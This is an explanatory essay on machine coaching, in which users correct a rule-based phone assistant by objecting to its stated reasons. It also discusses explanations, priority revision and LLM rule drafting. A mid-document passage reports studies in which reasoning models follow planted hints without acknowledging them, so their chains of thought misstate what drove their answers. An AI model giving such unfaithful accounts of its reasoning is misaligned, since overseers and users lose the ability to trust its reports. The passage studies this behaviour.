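Michael's method doesn't produce these proofs, so the program has to reconstruct the reason. It can look up the rules that would have given the missing conclusion and check which conditions failed. For the Saturday trip, this search would lead from r5 through r2 to r1, which does not apply at weekends.

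Michael's version of the answer is more helpful than this. His assistant also mentions that it is Saturday, that the phone is abroad and that the calendar shows a work trip, so the user only has to connect these facts to "at work" to give r8. But none of the six installed rules mentions being abroad or on a work trip, so the program could not have selected those two facts by following its rules. A phone may hold hundreds of facts about a given moment, and Michael does not explain how the assistant would choose the relevant ones.

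When two rules conflict and neither has priority, the assistant can show the user both. *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* calls such cases dilemmas. In its example, small beans in a bag are usually black and wrinkled ones are usually green. Given a small, wrinkled bean, the system offers both colours with the argument for each, and a person can decide between them. The phone's user needs to know whether the assistant abstained because of a gap or a dilemma, because a gap calls for a new rule and a dilemma calls for a priority between existing ones.

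A dilemma can also arise earlier in the reasoning than the conclusion the user asks about. If the user asks why the volume didn't change on the morning of the dentist's appointment, the assistant should trace the undecided conditions back to the two rules about being at work and ask the user about those.

Kifer and Swift describe a third truth value in ErgoAI, besides true and false. It covers both statements that the rules leave undefined and statements that remain unknown because the system limited its own computation. Someone who sees only "undefined" can't tell whether to change the rules or raise the limit.

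### What would have changed the decision

To answer this question, the program changes a fact and computes the conclusions again. For the colleague's call, any of four changes would have made the phone ring: a Saturday instead of a Tuesday, seven in the evening instead of 11:30am, no meeting, or the spouse as the caller. The last two would have made it ring quietly, because the user would still have been at work. At three in the morning, the phone would still have been silent, but because of r3 instead of r4.

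Each computation is fast, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of facts changed at once. With 50 facts there are 50 single changes, 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. An assistant should probably try single changes first and skip impossible combinations, such as a call that arrives both at noon and at night. It should also prefer changes the user could make or might expect to matter, rather than report, for example, that the phone would have rung on a Saturday.

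The same method can test changes to the rules. The assistant explains that the phone rings for the spouse's call because r7 has priority over r4, which accurately describes how the program rejected the argument for silence. The phone would still ring if the two rules were unranked, though a user might infer otherwise from this explanation. To silence it, the user would have to delete r7 or give r4 priority. An assistant should therefore not guess the effect of a rule change from the reasons for a decision, or the reverse.

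### How much to show

The longest chain in the example has four rules, and few people would want all of them after every call. In his ERCIM News article, Michael has the machine first break a decision down into a few higher-level concepts, and then expand on those if the person asks. His 2019 paper adds two requirements, taken from earlier work on learning from explanations. The listener must be able to use the explanation, and it must not be too specific to the occasion. "You were at work and in a meeting" meets both requirements better than "it was 11:30am on Tuesday".

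For the phone, these ideas suggest the following procedure:

1. State the decision and the conditions of the last rule: "I disabled ringing because a call came in and I may not interrupt you."
2. If the user asks about a condition, show the rule that established it: "I may not interrupt you because you are at work and in a meeting."
3. Continue one level at a time until only facts remain.
4. Mention a defeated rule only if the user expected a different result. A question that begins "why didn't you" shows this directly. A decision that differs from the assistant's usual behaviour is a weaker sign.
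5. If there is no conclusion, show the nearest rule and its missing condition, or both sides of the dilemma.

Starting with the last rule works well for both of Michael's corrections, because he could have given each one after hearing a single level of the explanation. "You may interrupt me when my spouse calls" contradicts a condition of r6, and "if I am abroad on a work trip, then I am at work" supplies the only condition of r5.

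But short explanations can lead users to correct the wrong rule. Suppose the user is at home on a public holiday that falls on a Monday. The calendar shows a meeting of the parents' association at 10am, and the phone stays silent when the user's sister calls. If the assistant says only that it may not interrupt, the user might reply that it may interrupt when the sister calls. This fixes her calls, but the assistant still concludes that the user is at work and keeps the volume low all day. An explanation one level deeper would have shown the user this mistaken conclusion.

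Shortening the chain from the other end has a different drawback. Borg and Bex allow an explanation to list only the facts that an argument starts from. On the public holiday, it would list that it is Monday, it is 10am, there is a meeting and a call came in. These facts are all true, but the explanation leaves out the faulty rule, r1.

An explanation that gives one chain of rules can also leave out another that leads to the same conclusion. On a Tuesday work trip abroad, both r2 and r8 establish that the user is at work. If the assistant mentions only the working hours, the user may add an exception to r2 and then wonder why nothing has changed. It would help if the assistant added "your work trip also shows this" when the user starts to correct one of the two rules.

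When several accepted arguments support a decision, the assistant can choose the one its user will find most convincing. Michael wants machines to learn how to make this choice. He gives the example of a user who is willing to turn the phone off at night but is not persuaded by the argument that this reduces their carbon footprint. The assistant still has to choose from the accepted arguments, because picking whatever reason persuaded people best would lose the main advantage of using rules.

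### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Albini and colleagues call this advantage descriptive accuracy, meaning that the content of an explanation corresponds to the internal working of the system. Michael's method has this property almost by definition. The explanation names rules that the marking procedure selected to reach the assistant's conclusions, and by Theorem 4.1 any argument the program assembles from them is accepted. Anybody can also check the explanation by deleting r4 and running the program again with the colleague's call, which makes the phone ring.

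Many large language models also give reasons, writing out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this reasoning faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the written steps. If the prompt influences the answer directly, the steps may look plausible without representing the computation that produced the answer. A language model's design allows this direct route, whereas the phone assistant can get from the facts to an action only through its rules.

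Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often models follow a hint without acknowledging it. The study gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints to the prompts, such as a suggestion that a particular option was correct. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers, which are what most users read.

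These percentages are approximate, because Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Planting hints in exam questions is also an artificial test. Still, even the best model left out the real influence in about one case in ten.

A chain of thought can also be hard to interpret when it does influence the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small language models solve mathematics problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step to measure how much that step changed the likely answer. In one solution, two error-checking steps looked equally important, but one made no difference and the other raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the solutions identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did,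 but much less well than the data allowed.

However, Du and colleagues cite findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, and in their own experiments the reasoning on harder problems more often contained at least one step that mattered. A chain of thought may therefore be quite informative when the problem is difficult. But nobody can assume that it is faithful in a given case. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, also stresses this and describes a test in which researchers change the factors that the model named as decisive and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

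One way around the problem, which Young mentions, is to have a language model translate the question into a program that computes the answer. The program's steps are then the real reasons for the answer, but this method, like a rule base, works only for questions that can be stated formally.

### When a neural network supplies the facts

The guarantee covers how the system gets from the facts to a decision, not how it obtained the facts. A calendar entry is easy to check, but a phone might use a neural network to recognise a meeting from the sound of voices. Michael's ERCIM News article describes a design for such systems.

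In this design, a neural module takes the raw input and produces output values, each corresponding to exactly one concept in a module of rules. A user can coach the rules as before, and the rules also help train the network. Suppose the phone rings on a Tuesday at 2pm and the user says it should have stayed silent. The program can work backwards through r6 and r4. Since it already has the fact that the user was at work, it can conclude that the network should have reported a meeting, and the recording becomes a training example.

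The network's output counts as an argument that other arguments can defeat. If the assistant has to act quickly, it can accept the network's report that the user is in a meeting without considering anything else. With more time, it can apply a rule such as "if the user is at home and the television is on, the user is not in a meeting". Michael compares these two modes to fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking in humans.

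The explanations cover the concepts that led to the decision, the alternatives that relied on defeated arguments, and whether the decision complies with the policy the user has taught. They do not cover why the network detected a meeting; if the user asks, the assistant can only answer that the network detected one. After a quick decision, the assistant also can't give reasons against the alternatives, because it never considered them.

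A more serious problem is that the network may attach the wrong meaning to a concept. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) discusses a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. During training, the car learns only whether stopping was correct. Since both concepts call for stopping, the network can learn to report a red light whenever it sees either one. The car then stops correctly for a pedestrian but gives a red light as the reason. If a later rule lets the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrians are on the road, it may drive on with people in front of it.

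Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, if the only requirement is that the digits in two images add up to 3, a network can read 1 as 2 and 2 as 1 and still meet it. Marconato and colleagues warn that accuracy on the training task cannot reveal a shortcut, and that the most direct remedy, labelling the concepts, is often unavailable.

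Michael's training method could produce shortcuts too, because it infers what the network should have reported from what the phone should have done. If the user also had a rule that silenced the phone while driving, the network might learn to report a meeting whenever it detected a car engine. Coaching offers some protection, since the user can ask for reasons even when the decision was right. A driver who asks why the phone is silent and is told "you are in a meeting" will notice the mistake at once, but they have to think to ask even though the phone behaved correctly.

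### When the words mean something else

A rule can mislead its user even when no neural network is involved. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) points out that a formal guarantee covers what a user wants only if the formal statement captures what the user meant. For example, the phone may treat every calendar entry with two or more people as a meeting. After a lunch with friends, the explanation "you were in a meeting" would match the phone's computation, but the user would call it false.

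The program has only the rules and sensors that establish a literal and the rules that use it, but a familiar name suggests that it shares the user's understanding of the word. If the developers had called a literal `c17` instead of `in_meeting`, the program would behave identically, but users would ask what the literal meant.

Giving the reason behind a reason often exposes the difference. From "You were in a meeting because your calendar shows lunch with Anna and Tom", the user can see what the phone counts as a meeting. This is another reason for developers to derive "in a meeting" from the calendar entry with a rule. If they store it as a fact instead, the explanation ends before the user can see what went wrong.

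## Taking a correction

Once the assistant has given its reasons, the user can object to them. A round of machine coaching has four steps:

1. *Decision.* The assistant reads the context, computes its conclusions and acts on them.
2. *Request for reasons.* The user asks why, and the assistant names the rules it used.
3. *Objection.* The user rejects one of these rules or supplies one that is missing.
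4. *Integration.* The assistant changes its rule base and uses the new version from the next decision on.

Michael allows this conversation to take place right after the event, whenever the user asks, or in a scheduled session. If it takes place later, the assistant first has to find the call the user means in its records. It should therefore store the facts of each decision with the rules it held at the time. Otherwise, a user who asks on Friday about a call on Monday may hear reasons that the assistant only learned on Wednesday.

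### The four objections

To prove anything about coaching, Michael replaces free conversation with a fixed protocol. He assumes the user has a private rule base of the same form as the machine's. In each context, the machine presents y, the set of rules it relies on. The user compares y with the rules in their own accepted arguments and either gives no advice or makes one of four objections.

| Objection | When the user makes it | Phone example | What the machine does |
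|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised | y contains a rule that the user does not hold | A baker who starts work at 4am misses a call at 5am, and the assistant cites r3. "I have no rule against calls at night." | deletes r3 |
| Superfluous | y contains a rule that contributes to no argument in this context | The assistant silences a call at 2am on a Saturday at home and cites r4 as well as r3 and r6. "I wasn't at work, so r4 has nothing to do with it." | deletes r4 |
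| Incomplete | y lacks a rule from the user's accepted arguments, and adding it to y would complete a further argument | The phone rings loudly on the Saturday work trip. "If I am abroad on a work trip, then I am at work." | adds r8 |
| Indefensible | the user has a counterargument to an argument in y, and none of the user's accepted arguments attacks it | The assistant silences the spouse's call during the Tuesday meeting. "You may interrupt me when my spouse calls!" | adds r7 with priority over r3 and r4 |

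Even if the baker was glad to miss the 5am call, they still have advice to give, because they don't accept rule r3.

Deleting r4 because it was irrelevant one Saturday night seems excessive, since the rule is still good on working days and the user would have to supply it again. But a machine that cites only the rules in its accepted arguments never receives the objection that a rule is irrelevant, because every rule it cites contributes to an argument. Nor does a machine that starts with an empty rule base receive the first objection, that the user doesn't recognise a rule, because all its rules come from the user. Unrecognised rules matter for an assistant like the one in the example, which starts with six rules its developers chose.

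Because of how "incomplete" is defined, the user can add only rules whose conditions the machine can already establish. Suppose the assistant had started with no rules and the user wanted calls silenced during meetings. The user could not begin with r4, because the assistant could not yet conclude "at work". They would have to supply r1, r2, r4 and r6 in that order, one per round. Installing some rules in advance spares the user these rounds.

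The spouse's call also meets the definition of "incomplete", because r7 is one of the user's accepted rules and would complete a new argument. The machine adds r7 with the same priorities whichever objection the user chooses, but the difference between the two matters when the user is undecided.

Suppose the user holds both r2 and the rule "if I have a dentist's appointment that day, I am not at work", and has no view on which should take priority. On the morning of an appointment, the machine concludes from r2 that the user is at work. The dentist rule gives the user a counterargument that none of their accepted arguments attacks, so they object, and the machine adds the dentist rule above r2. At the next appointment, it concludes that the user is not at work. The user now objects using r2, and the machine moves r2 back above the dentist rule. This can continue indefinitely. Only abstention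 would satisfy the user, but the machine never abstains here because it always ranks the rule it has just received above its rivals.

### What the theorem guarantees

Michael's Theorem 4.3 excludes such cases by assuming that the user's priorities allow all the rules to be put in a single order from weakest to strongest. The theorem adapts a 1984 framework called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a learner must, with high probability, learn to label most new examples correctly. In coaching, the machine predicts before it receives advice, and the advice need not include the right answer. The goal is for the machine to make predictions that draw no advice.

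Let h(x) be the machine's prediction in context x, and let f(x, y) be the user's response to prediction y. Michael calls h *(1 − ε)-approximately conformant* if

```
f(x, h(x)) = "no advice"   with probability at least 1 − ε
```

when x comes from D, the distribution of situations that the machine encounters. A *conformant learner* is an algorithm that finds such an h with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution, the values of ε and δ, and the particular user from a given class. It is efficient if the time it needs grows only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ, the size of a context and the size of the description of the user's feedback.

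By Theorem 4.3, an efficient conformant learner exists for users who follow the protocol and whose rules can be ordered in this way. After a reasonable amount of coaching, the user will therefore, with high probability, give no further advice in most situations. The learner can wait for situations to arise instead of inventing test cases.

Michael's proof sketch starts the machine with an empty rule base. In each situation, the machine shows the user the rules from its accepted arguments, and the user responds. The machine deletes any rule the user calls unrecognised or superfluous, and adds any missing rule or counterargument with priority over the existing rules it contradicts. It stops once the user has had no advice for m situations in a row.

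A standard calculation shows how large m has to be. If a rule base draws advice in more than 5% of situations, the chance that it draws none in m independent situations is less than 0.95^m. If the machine goes through 100 versions of its rule base with m = 150, the chance that it stops too early with any of them is less than 100 × 0.95^150, or about 4.6%. On a phone that receives ten calls a day, 150 calls without an objection would take 15 days.

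Michael argues that this protocol allows a machine to learn more than it could from labelled examples. He had earlier found that efficient learning limits how deeply a machine can chain rules it learns by itself. Coaching avoids this limit, presumably because the user supplies intermediate concepts, such as "at work", that the machine would otherwise have to discover.

The theorem holds only if the user responds to every decision the machine presents, but the owner of a phone never hears about most silenced calls. The user's private rules must also stay the same, and future situations must resemble past ones, so the guarantee could fail if the user starts a new job. An assistant that treats a lack of complaints as agreement would also confuse a satisfied user with one who has given up.

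The theorem also does not guarantee that the advice is right. If the user wrongly believes that the office closes at noon on Fridays, a conformant machine will learn the same error. Michael describes the guarantee as subjective, because it concerns whether the explanations convince a particular user.

### Coaching by simulated coaches

Markos and colleagues tested coaching in 2022 with algorithms as coaches. They explain that people tire and change their behaviour over a long experiment, and that nobody can score what a machine has learned against a policy that exists only in a person's head. An algorithm can coach towards a policy the researchers have written down.

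They generated 132 target policies over 20 atoms. The policies differed in the number of rules, the number of conditions per rule and how often the rules alternated between the two conclusions. All rules were one-step rules, and every context specified whether each of the 20 atoms was true. For each policy, they sampled 1,000 random contexts, labelled them and removed those on which the policy reached no conclusion. They gave the coach 70% of the rest as examples and kept the other 30% for the final test. They used a further 500 contexts for coaching.

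The coach never saw the target policy itself, only these examples. Markos and colleagues intended this to resemble a person who has relevant experience but cannot recite the rules behind it. They compared four kinds of coach:

- The *full-path* coach trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. When the learner disagreed with the tree, the coach gave every condition on the path to the tree's answer as a new rule.
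- The *short-path* coach used the same kind of tree but gave only the first part of the path. This part had to be more specific than the learner's reason and lead to the same answer as the full path.
- The *forest* coach trained 20 trees, each on a random 10% of the examples, and chose the most specific path among those that agreed with the majority.
- The *evolutionary* coach started from a rule that described one context completely and tried removing conditions, keeping changes that improved the learner's results on the examples.

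To let the spouse's call through, the full-path coach might say "you may interrupt if my spouse calls during a meeting at work on a weekday afternoon", while the short-path coach might say "you may interrupt if my spouse calls during a meeting".

The average results on the test contexts at the end of coaching were:

| Coach | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full path | 93% | about 3% | 4% |
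| Short path | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Forest | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Evolutionary | 80% | 19% | 1% |

The published table lists the full-path coach's average share of wrong answers as zero, but the other two shares add up to about 97%, so the zero is probably a misprint.

From the learning curves, Markos and colleagues estimate that about 10 to 20 pieces of advice are enough for relatively high performance. This is encouraging, since 20 atoms allow more than a million different contexts. The learner ended up with fewer rules than the target policy with the two single-tree coaches, but more with the other two.

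Each rule from the full-path coach covered few contexts but was usually right about them, so the learner slowly replaced abstentions with correct answers. The short-path coach's advice covered more contexts and introduced some mistakes, most of which later advice corrected. The forest and evolutionary coaches reduced abstentions quickly at first, but many of the resulting mistakes remained. Markos and colleagues suggest that each new piece of advice from these two coaches probably caused nearly as many mistakes as it corrected.

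They attribute the difference to the greedy search behind this advice and to these two coaches ignoring the learner's reasons. The second explanation is doubtful, because the full-path coach, as they describe it, ignored those reasons too. Poor generalisation seems to have been part of the problem for the evolutionary coach, whose learner was right on 94% of the coach's own examples but only 80% of the test contexts. Each tree in the forest had little data. The experiment therefore supports cautious advice over greedy advice but does not show how much caution alone contributed.

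Some of the variation in accuracy between policies is also unexplained. Markos and colleagues expected policies with long runs of rules that share a conclusion to be hard, and with the full-path coach the learner was right on 88% of contexts for these policies. But it did almost as badly (89%) on policies whose rules seldom switch between the two conclusions, although their structure is simpler.

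A phone assistant would face harder conditions than this learner. It often lacks facts, its rules build on each other, and a user may not describe exceptions as precisely as a decision tree does. Markos and colleagues planned a study with human coaches to find out whether people give similar advice, stay consistent and find the protocol easy. No such study appears to have been published since.

### An exception that disappears

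The rule against interruptions after midnight overrode r7 because newer rules take priority. The same can happen with advice that doesn't seem to concern the spouse. Suppose the rule base contains r7, and a client calls while the user is having coffee with the director. The phone rings because no meeting is in progress. Afterwards the user says, "Never interrupt me when I am with the director."

The assistant adds the rule "if the user is with the director, the assistant may not interrupt". (We can assume that it can detect this, for example from the director's phone nearby.) The new rule contradicts only r7, so the assistant gives it priority over r7. The user was thinking about clients, but the spouse can no longer get through either when the director is present.

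This isn't obvious from the list of rules. Rule r7 is still there, still has priority over r3 and r4, and still lets the spouse's calls through in every other meeting. The phone's behaviour gives no hint either, because a silenced call disturbs nobody. The user may find out only when the spouse asks why they didn't answer.

If the call came during a meeting with the director at work, the assistant could also give an unhelpful reason for silencing it. The director rule defeats r7, which was all that defeated r4, so the program accepts the argument from r4 again and now has two accepted arguments for not interrupting. "You were at work and in a meeting" would be true, but it would confuse a user who added r7 to override that reason. The assistant should instead answer, "You were with the director, and your rule about the director takes priority over your rule about your spouse."

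The user can then choose between several repairs:

- If the spouse should always get through, the user can say so again. The assistant already has r7, so it gives r7 priority over the director rule and deletes the opposite priority.
- If only urgent calls should get through, the user can add a narrower rule, such as "if my spouse calls twice within five minutes, you may interrupt". As the newest rule, it has priority over the director rule.
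- If the user really did mean "never", nothing needs to change.

Ranking rules by specificity would not have prevented the problem, because neither the director rule nor r7 includes all of the other's conditions. Ripple-down rules, an older method for building expert systems, limit the damage by applying each correction only to cases the faulty rule decided.

The simulated coaches' loose advice probably did harm in the same way, since the learner placed each new rule above the older ones. This suggests that users should say which circumstances they mean when they correct the assistant. For example, "Don't let clients interrupt me when I am with the director" would not have overridden r7.

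### Changing only the priorities

The first repair for the director rule changes no rules. Governatori and colleagues study this kind of correction in defeasible logic and distinguish three aims: to stop concluding p, to conclude the opposite of p instead, or to start concluding p.

One example concerns a couple who both have cystic fibrosis and want medically assisted reproduction to have a healthy child. An Italian law allows the techniques only in cases of sterility, and the couple are not sterile. Standard medical practice in 15 EU countries would make them candidates. The Italian judge refuses the request, giving the law priority because medical practice does not have the same legal force. The European Court of Human Rights keeps the same facts and rules but reverses the priority, which reverses the conclusion.

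Changing priorities cannot replace a missing rule such as r7 or r8, and even when a suitable change exists, it can be hard to find. Governatori and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete by translating a well-known logical puzzle into rules. Each clause in the puzzle has three options, and the aim is to set every variable to true or false so that each clause has at least one true option. In the translation, a priority between two opposing rules sets a variable's value, and the system stops concluding p only if every clause has a true option. A fast general method for revising priorities would therefore also solve these puzzles quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

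There may also be several ways to change a conclusion, with different consequences later. Suppose r1 and r2 support p, r3 and r4 oppose it, r1 has priority over r3, and r2 has priority over r4. To reverse the conclusion, one can either give r4 priority over both r1 and r2, or give r3 priority over r1 and r4 priority over r2. The first option relies on r4 alone, so if someone later adds a rule that defeats r4, the whole revision has to start again. Under the second option, it is then enough to give r3 priority over r2 as well.

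On a phone, changing priorities is most useful for restoring an exception that newer advice has overridden.

### Revising beliefs

Another approach comes from belief revision, the study of how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them. Researchers state postulates, which are general conditions that any reasonable change should satisfy. *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (Rago and Martinez, 2024) applies these to feedback on a classifier, a program that assigns cases to categories.

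They describe the classifier with two sets of rules. One records known cases and their categories, and the other contains general explanations. A user's feedback is a further rule, and the system must decide what to do if it clashes with the rest. Rago and Martinez consider three situations:

- During development, one person is debugging the system, so the feedback takes priority over everything the system already has.
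- During evaluation, a small group is refining it, so the system balances new feedback against existing rules and may alter either.
- After commercial release, many people send feedback, so existing rules take priority and the system may accept only part of a new one.

They then examine five postulates:

| Postulate | Meaning | Where it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Success | the system always accepts the feedback | development; weaker versions elsewhere |
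| Inclusion | the result contains only old rules and the feedback | a weaker version after release; development and evaluation may need new versions |
| Consistency | the resulting rules do not assign incompatible categories to a case | everywhere, if it requires only that feedback not introduce contradictions |
| Relevance | the system removes an old rule only if it contributes to a contradiction | everywhere |
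| Uniformity | if two pieces of feedback clash with the old rules in the same way, the system keeps the same old rules after either | everywhere |

A personal assistant with one user is closest to the development case, and machine coaching satisfies the success postulate for advice that doesn't contradict a fact. It differs on consistency. Rago and Martinez would call r4 and r7 inconsistent because they give opposite answers when the spouse calls during a meeting. The rules in their framework have no priorities, so a system that added r7 would have to delete r4 or narrow it to meetings in which somebody else calls. Strict inclusion would rule out narrowing, because the narrower rule is neither an old rule nor the feedback. This is one reason Rago and Martinez propose new versions of that postulate.

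Narrowing has one advantage over priorities in the case of the director. A system that gave priority to the new rule could rewrite r7 as "if my spouse calls and I am not with the director, you may interrupt", which would make the lost exception visible in the rule's text. But restoring the exception would mean rewriting r7 again, whereas machine coaching keeps the original rule and only has to change a priority.

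Accepting only part of a rule can also be unfair. Rago and Martinez give the example of a system that applies a feedback rule to one ethnic minority when the user meant it for the whole population. Their proposal is theoretical, and they do not test it with users. Their revisions change only the rules that describe the classifier, so the classifier decides as before until somebody retrains it. In machine coaching, a correction takes effect immediately because the assistant uses the rules themselves to decide.

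### Checking advice against examples

Machine coaching gives the user no immediate sign that a new rule is too broad, whereas argument-based machine learning does, because it tests each explanation against labelled examples. *Automated Feedback Generation for Argument-Based Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, by Guid, Pavlič and Možina, uses this method to teach students to judge whether a company is creditworthy.

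The program first learns rules from the examples and finds the example that its rules predict worst, averaging the errors over repeated tests. It then asks the person why that example has its label. If the person answers that a company has a good credit score because it has little debt, the program looks for companies with little debt and a bad score. It shows the person these counterexamples and asks how they differ from the first company. The person refines the argument, and the program learns new rules that take it into account.

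Guid and colleagues had data on 325 Slovenian companies, 180 with good scores and 145 with bad ones. They first worked with a financial expert, who over ten rounds introduced nine new attributes, including the ratio of debt to total assets. Students who later used these attributes in their arguments reached accuracies of up to 97%, the best result reported. The paper does not compare the method with coaching.

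The program also rates each argument with the formula

```
Q = (p + m · p₀) / (p + n + m)
```

where p is the number of companies that fit the argument and have the expected score, n is the number that fit it but have the opposite score, and p₀ is the share of companies one would expect to have that score without the argument. Guid and colleagues set m to 2. The argument that a company has a good score because its equity ratio is above about 40 fits 51 good companies and 14 bad ones, and receives a rating of 0.77. An argument that fits only the company in question has no counterexamples, but its rating would be only about 0.70. The formula therefore discourages explanations that are too narrow as well as those that are too broad.

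The phone assistant could use the same search for counterexamples. When the user gives the director rule, the assistant could apply it to past calls and list the ones the user answered but the rule would have silenced. If the user had ever answered a call from the spouse while with the director, that call would be on the list, and the user could restore the exception before missing another of the spouse's calls.

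The search of past calls finds nothing if the spouse has never called at such a time. The assistant can still detect the problem by comparing the rules, because "with the director" and "number S is calling" can both be true, and the two rules then disagree. But this comparison also finds combinations that may never occur, so a phone with many exceptions could produce a long list of them.

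## Turning ordinary language into rules

Every correction so far has required turning the user's words into a rule, as when the user says "You may interrupt me when my spouse calls" and the assistant adds r7. Michael describes the result of this step but not a program that performs it, and few users could write r7 themselves. Wang, Fodor and Kifer (2023), in *Knowledge Authoring for Rules and Actions*, note that even experts in a subject have great difficulty putting their knowledge into correct logic, and that specialists who could help them are scarce.

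A designer can restrict the language people use, write translation rules for ordinary sentences, or have a large language model draft the rules.

### Restricting the language

A controlled natural language is a small part of English with fixed sentence patterns, each of which has one translation into logic. Michael suggested that coaches might use one. The program matches the sentence to a pattern, looks up each phrase in its vocabulary and writes the rule:

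```
Input:   If there is a call and the caller is number S,
         then you may interrupt.
Output:  R7 :: call, number_s implies may_interrupt
```

If no pattern fits, the program rejects the sentence instead of guessing. Wang and colleagues report very high accuracy for an earlier system of this kind, but they measured it on facts and questions, which are simpler than rules with exceptions.

The drawback is that users have to learn the patterns. A program that requires "if" and "then" would reject the sentence about the spouse, although English speakers understand it. A form can help, as in the argument explorer that Bowers and colleagues built. Users can write statements in plain English, connect them with IF and THEN, and mark each rule as strict or defeasible, without a language model. But the program doesn't interpret the statements' wording. If a user entered "you may disturb me"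 instead of reusing "you may interrupt me", the program would treat the two as unrelated.

### Translation rules that a person can inspect

The translator can also be a prioritised rule base. Ioannou and Michael, in *A Coachable Parser of Natural Language Advice*, develop this idea from their own work of 2021, using the example of a driver who advises a self-driving car. Their system works in three steps:

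1. Standard language software labels each word with its part of speech and its grammatical relations, for example that "signs" is the subject of "blurry".
2. Translation rules turn these labels into pieces of a logical rule.
3. A generator assembles the pieces.

A fictional expert starts with an empty translator and coaches it on four sentences. In the results, an exclamation mark indicates an action, and ESP is the car's traction control.

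| Advice | Result | What the expert added |
|---|---|---|
| If signs are blurry, activate ESP | `blurry(X1), sign(X1) implies !activate(esp)` | seven rules and a declared conflict |
| When ESP is inactive, decrease speed | `inactive(esp), speed(X1) implies !decrease(X1)` | nothing |
| Increase the distance when Joe is driving | `drive(joe), distance(X1) implies !increase(X1)` | a rule for clauses such as "is driving" |
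| Engage the lights when the road is wet | `wet(X1), road(X1), light(X2) implies !activate(X2)` | a rule that "engage" means "activate" |

The translator needs priorities because its rules have exceptions too. A general rule turns "activate ESP" into "activate anything that is an ESP", and a more specific rule for named things overrides it.

The main advantage of this method is that translation failures are easy to locate and fix. The driver habitually says "engage", which is not one of the four actions the translator recognizes, so at first the car replies that it cannot interpret "engage". The driver then knows exactly which word to explain, and one new rule permanently fixes the problem.

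But the grammatical labels can be wrong. In the first sentence, the language software labelled "activate" as an ordinary present-tense verb instead of a command. This did no harm because the translation rule accepts any kind of verb, but a rule that accepted only commands would have failed.

The demonstration covers very little English. Conditions must have the form "X is Y", actions must be commands, and sentences cannot contain pronouns or negation. "You may interrupt me when my spouse calls" is excluded because its condition has the wrong form, its action is a permission, and it uses pronouns. The expert also has to write the translation rules in logic, so a driver cannot yet explain "engage" to the car without help. Ioannou and Michael did not measure accuracy and left a user study for later.

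### Language models that draft rules

A large language model can handle far more varied sentences, so recent systems use one to draft rules and leave the reasoning to a separate program. In the tool by Bowers and colleagues, adding a rule works as follows:

1. The user describes the rule in plain English.
2. The model receives the request and the current rule base. It returns a structured proposal with the conditions, the conclusion, the type of rule and its strength, plus an English description of any new literal.
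3. A conventional program rejects proposals with missing names, references to unknown rules or impossible combinations. The model gets three attempts.
4. A second call to a model looks for mismatches between the request and the proposal. It can warn the user but not block the rule.
5. The user sees the rule as a sentence and in symbols, and applies, refines or cancels it.

These checks ensure that the rule is well formed, but only the second model and the user check its meaning. Bowers and colleagues give no error rates. They admit a language model to the service only if it passes every test case in every repetition, but the tests check only that each proposal uses the expected operation, such as adding a rule, so a proposal can pass with the wrong condition.

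In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately language models translated part of an Australian telecommunications consumer code into defeasible rules about what companies must, may and must not do. The test text had 22 passages, for which experts had written 52 rules. The best overall result came from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on similar passages. It produced 45 rules, 36 of which matched an expert's rule in both conditions and conclusion, leaving 16 of the experts' rules unmatched.

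The models always labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly in this comparison. The examples of errors from the experiments include:

- *A missing general rule.* A model listed four situations in which a company may close a complaint but omitted the rule that it normally may not.
- *Invented conditions.* Some rules depended on statements that had nothing to do with the legal text.
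- *"And" instead of "or".* A rule required several conditions together when any one of them should have been enough.
- *Exceptions copied into the general rule.* A model prohibited closing a complaint if the consumer had not consented *and* three clauses had not been met. "There is a complaint" would have been a sufficient condition, because separate rules covered the exceptions.
- *Unclear names.* A literal called `compliedWithClauseC` did not show which clause C it meant.

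The fourth error is the same mistake as patching r6 to exclude the spouse's number. Avoiding it requires a priority that lets the permission override the general prohibition. But none of the six questions that Horner and colleagues used to score rules is about whether the priorities are right.

The matching figures probably understate the models' performance a little, because a model lost marks if it correctly split one expert rule into several. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

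A phone assistant has to recognise when new advice concerns something it already has a name for. In one of the failed experiments, Horner and colleagues gave the models a list of earlier names to reuse. The models reused more of them, but often in the wrong places. Bowers and colleagues also tell their model to reuse names, but their program can only check that a name exists, not that it is the right one.

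Rules that don't compile cause a different problem. *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to translate guidelines into ErgoAI. Kifer and Swift say a US defence research project also translates English into this language. The *LOGicalThought* system corrects simple syntax errors, keeps the rules that compile and discards the rest. If a discarded rule is an exception, the general rule stays in force without it. A phone that dropped r7 this way would keep silencing the spouse's calls, so it should tell the user that the rule failed to compile.

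### LLM-COGNICA

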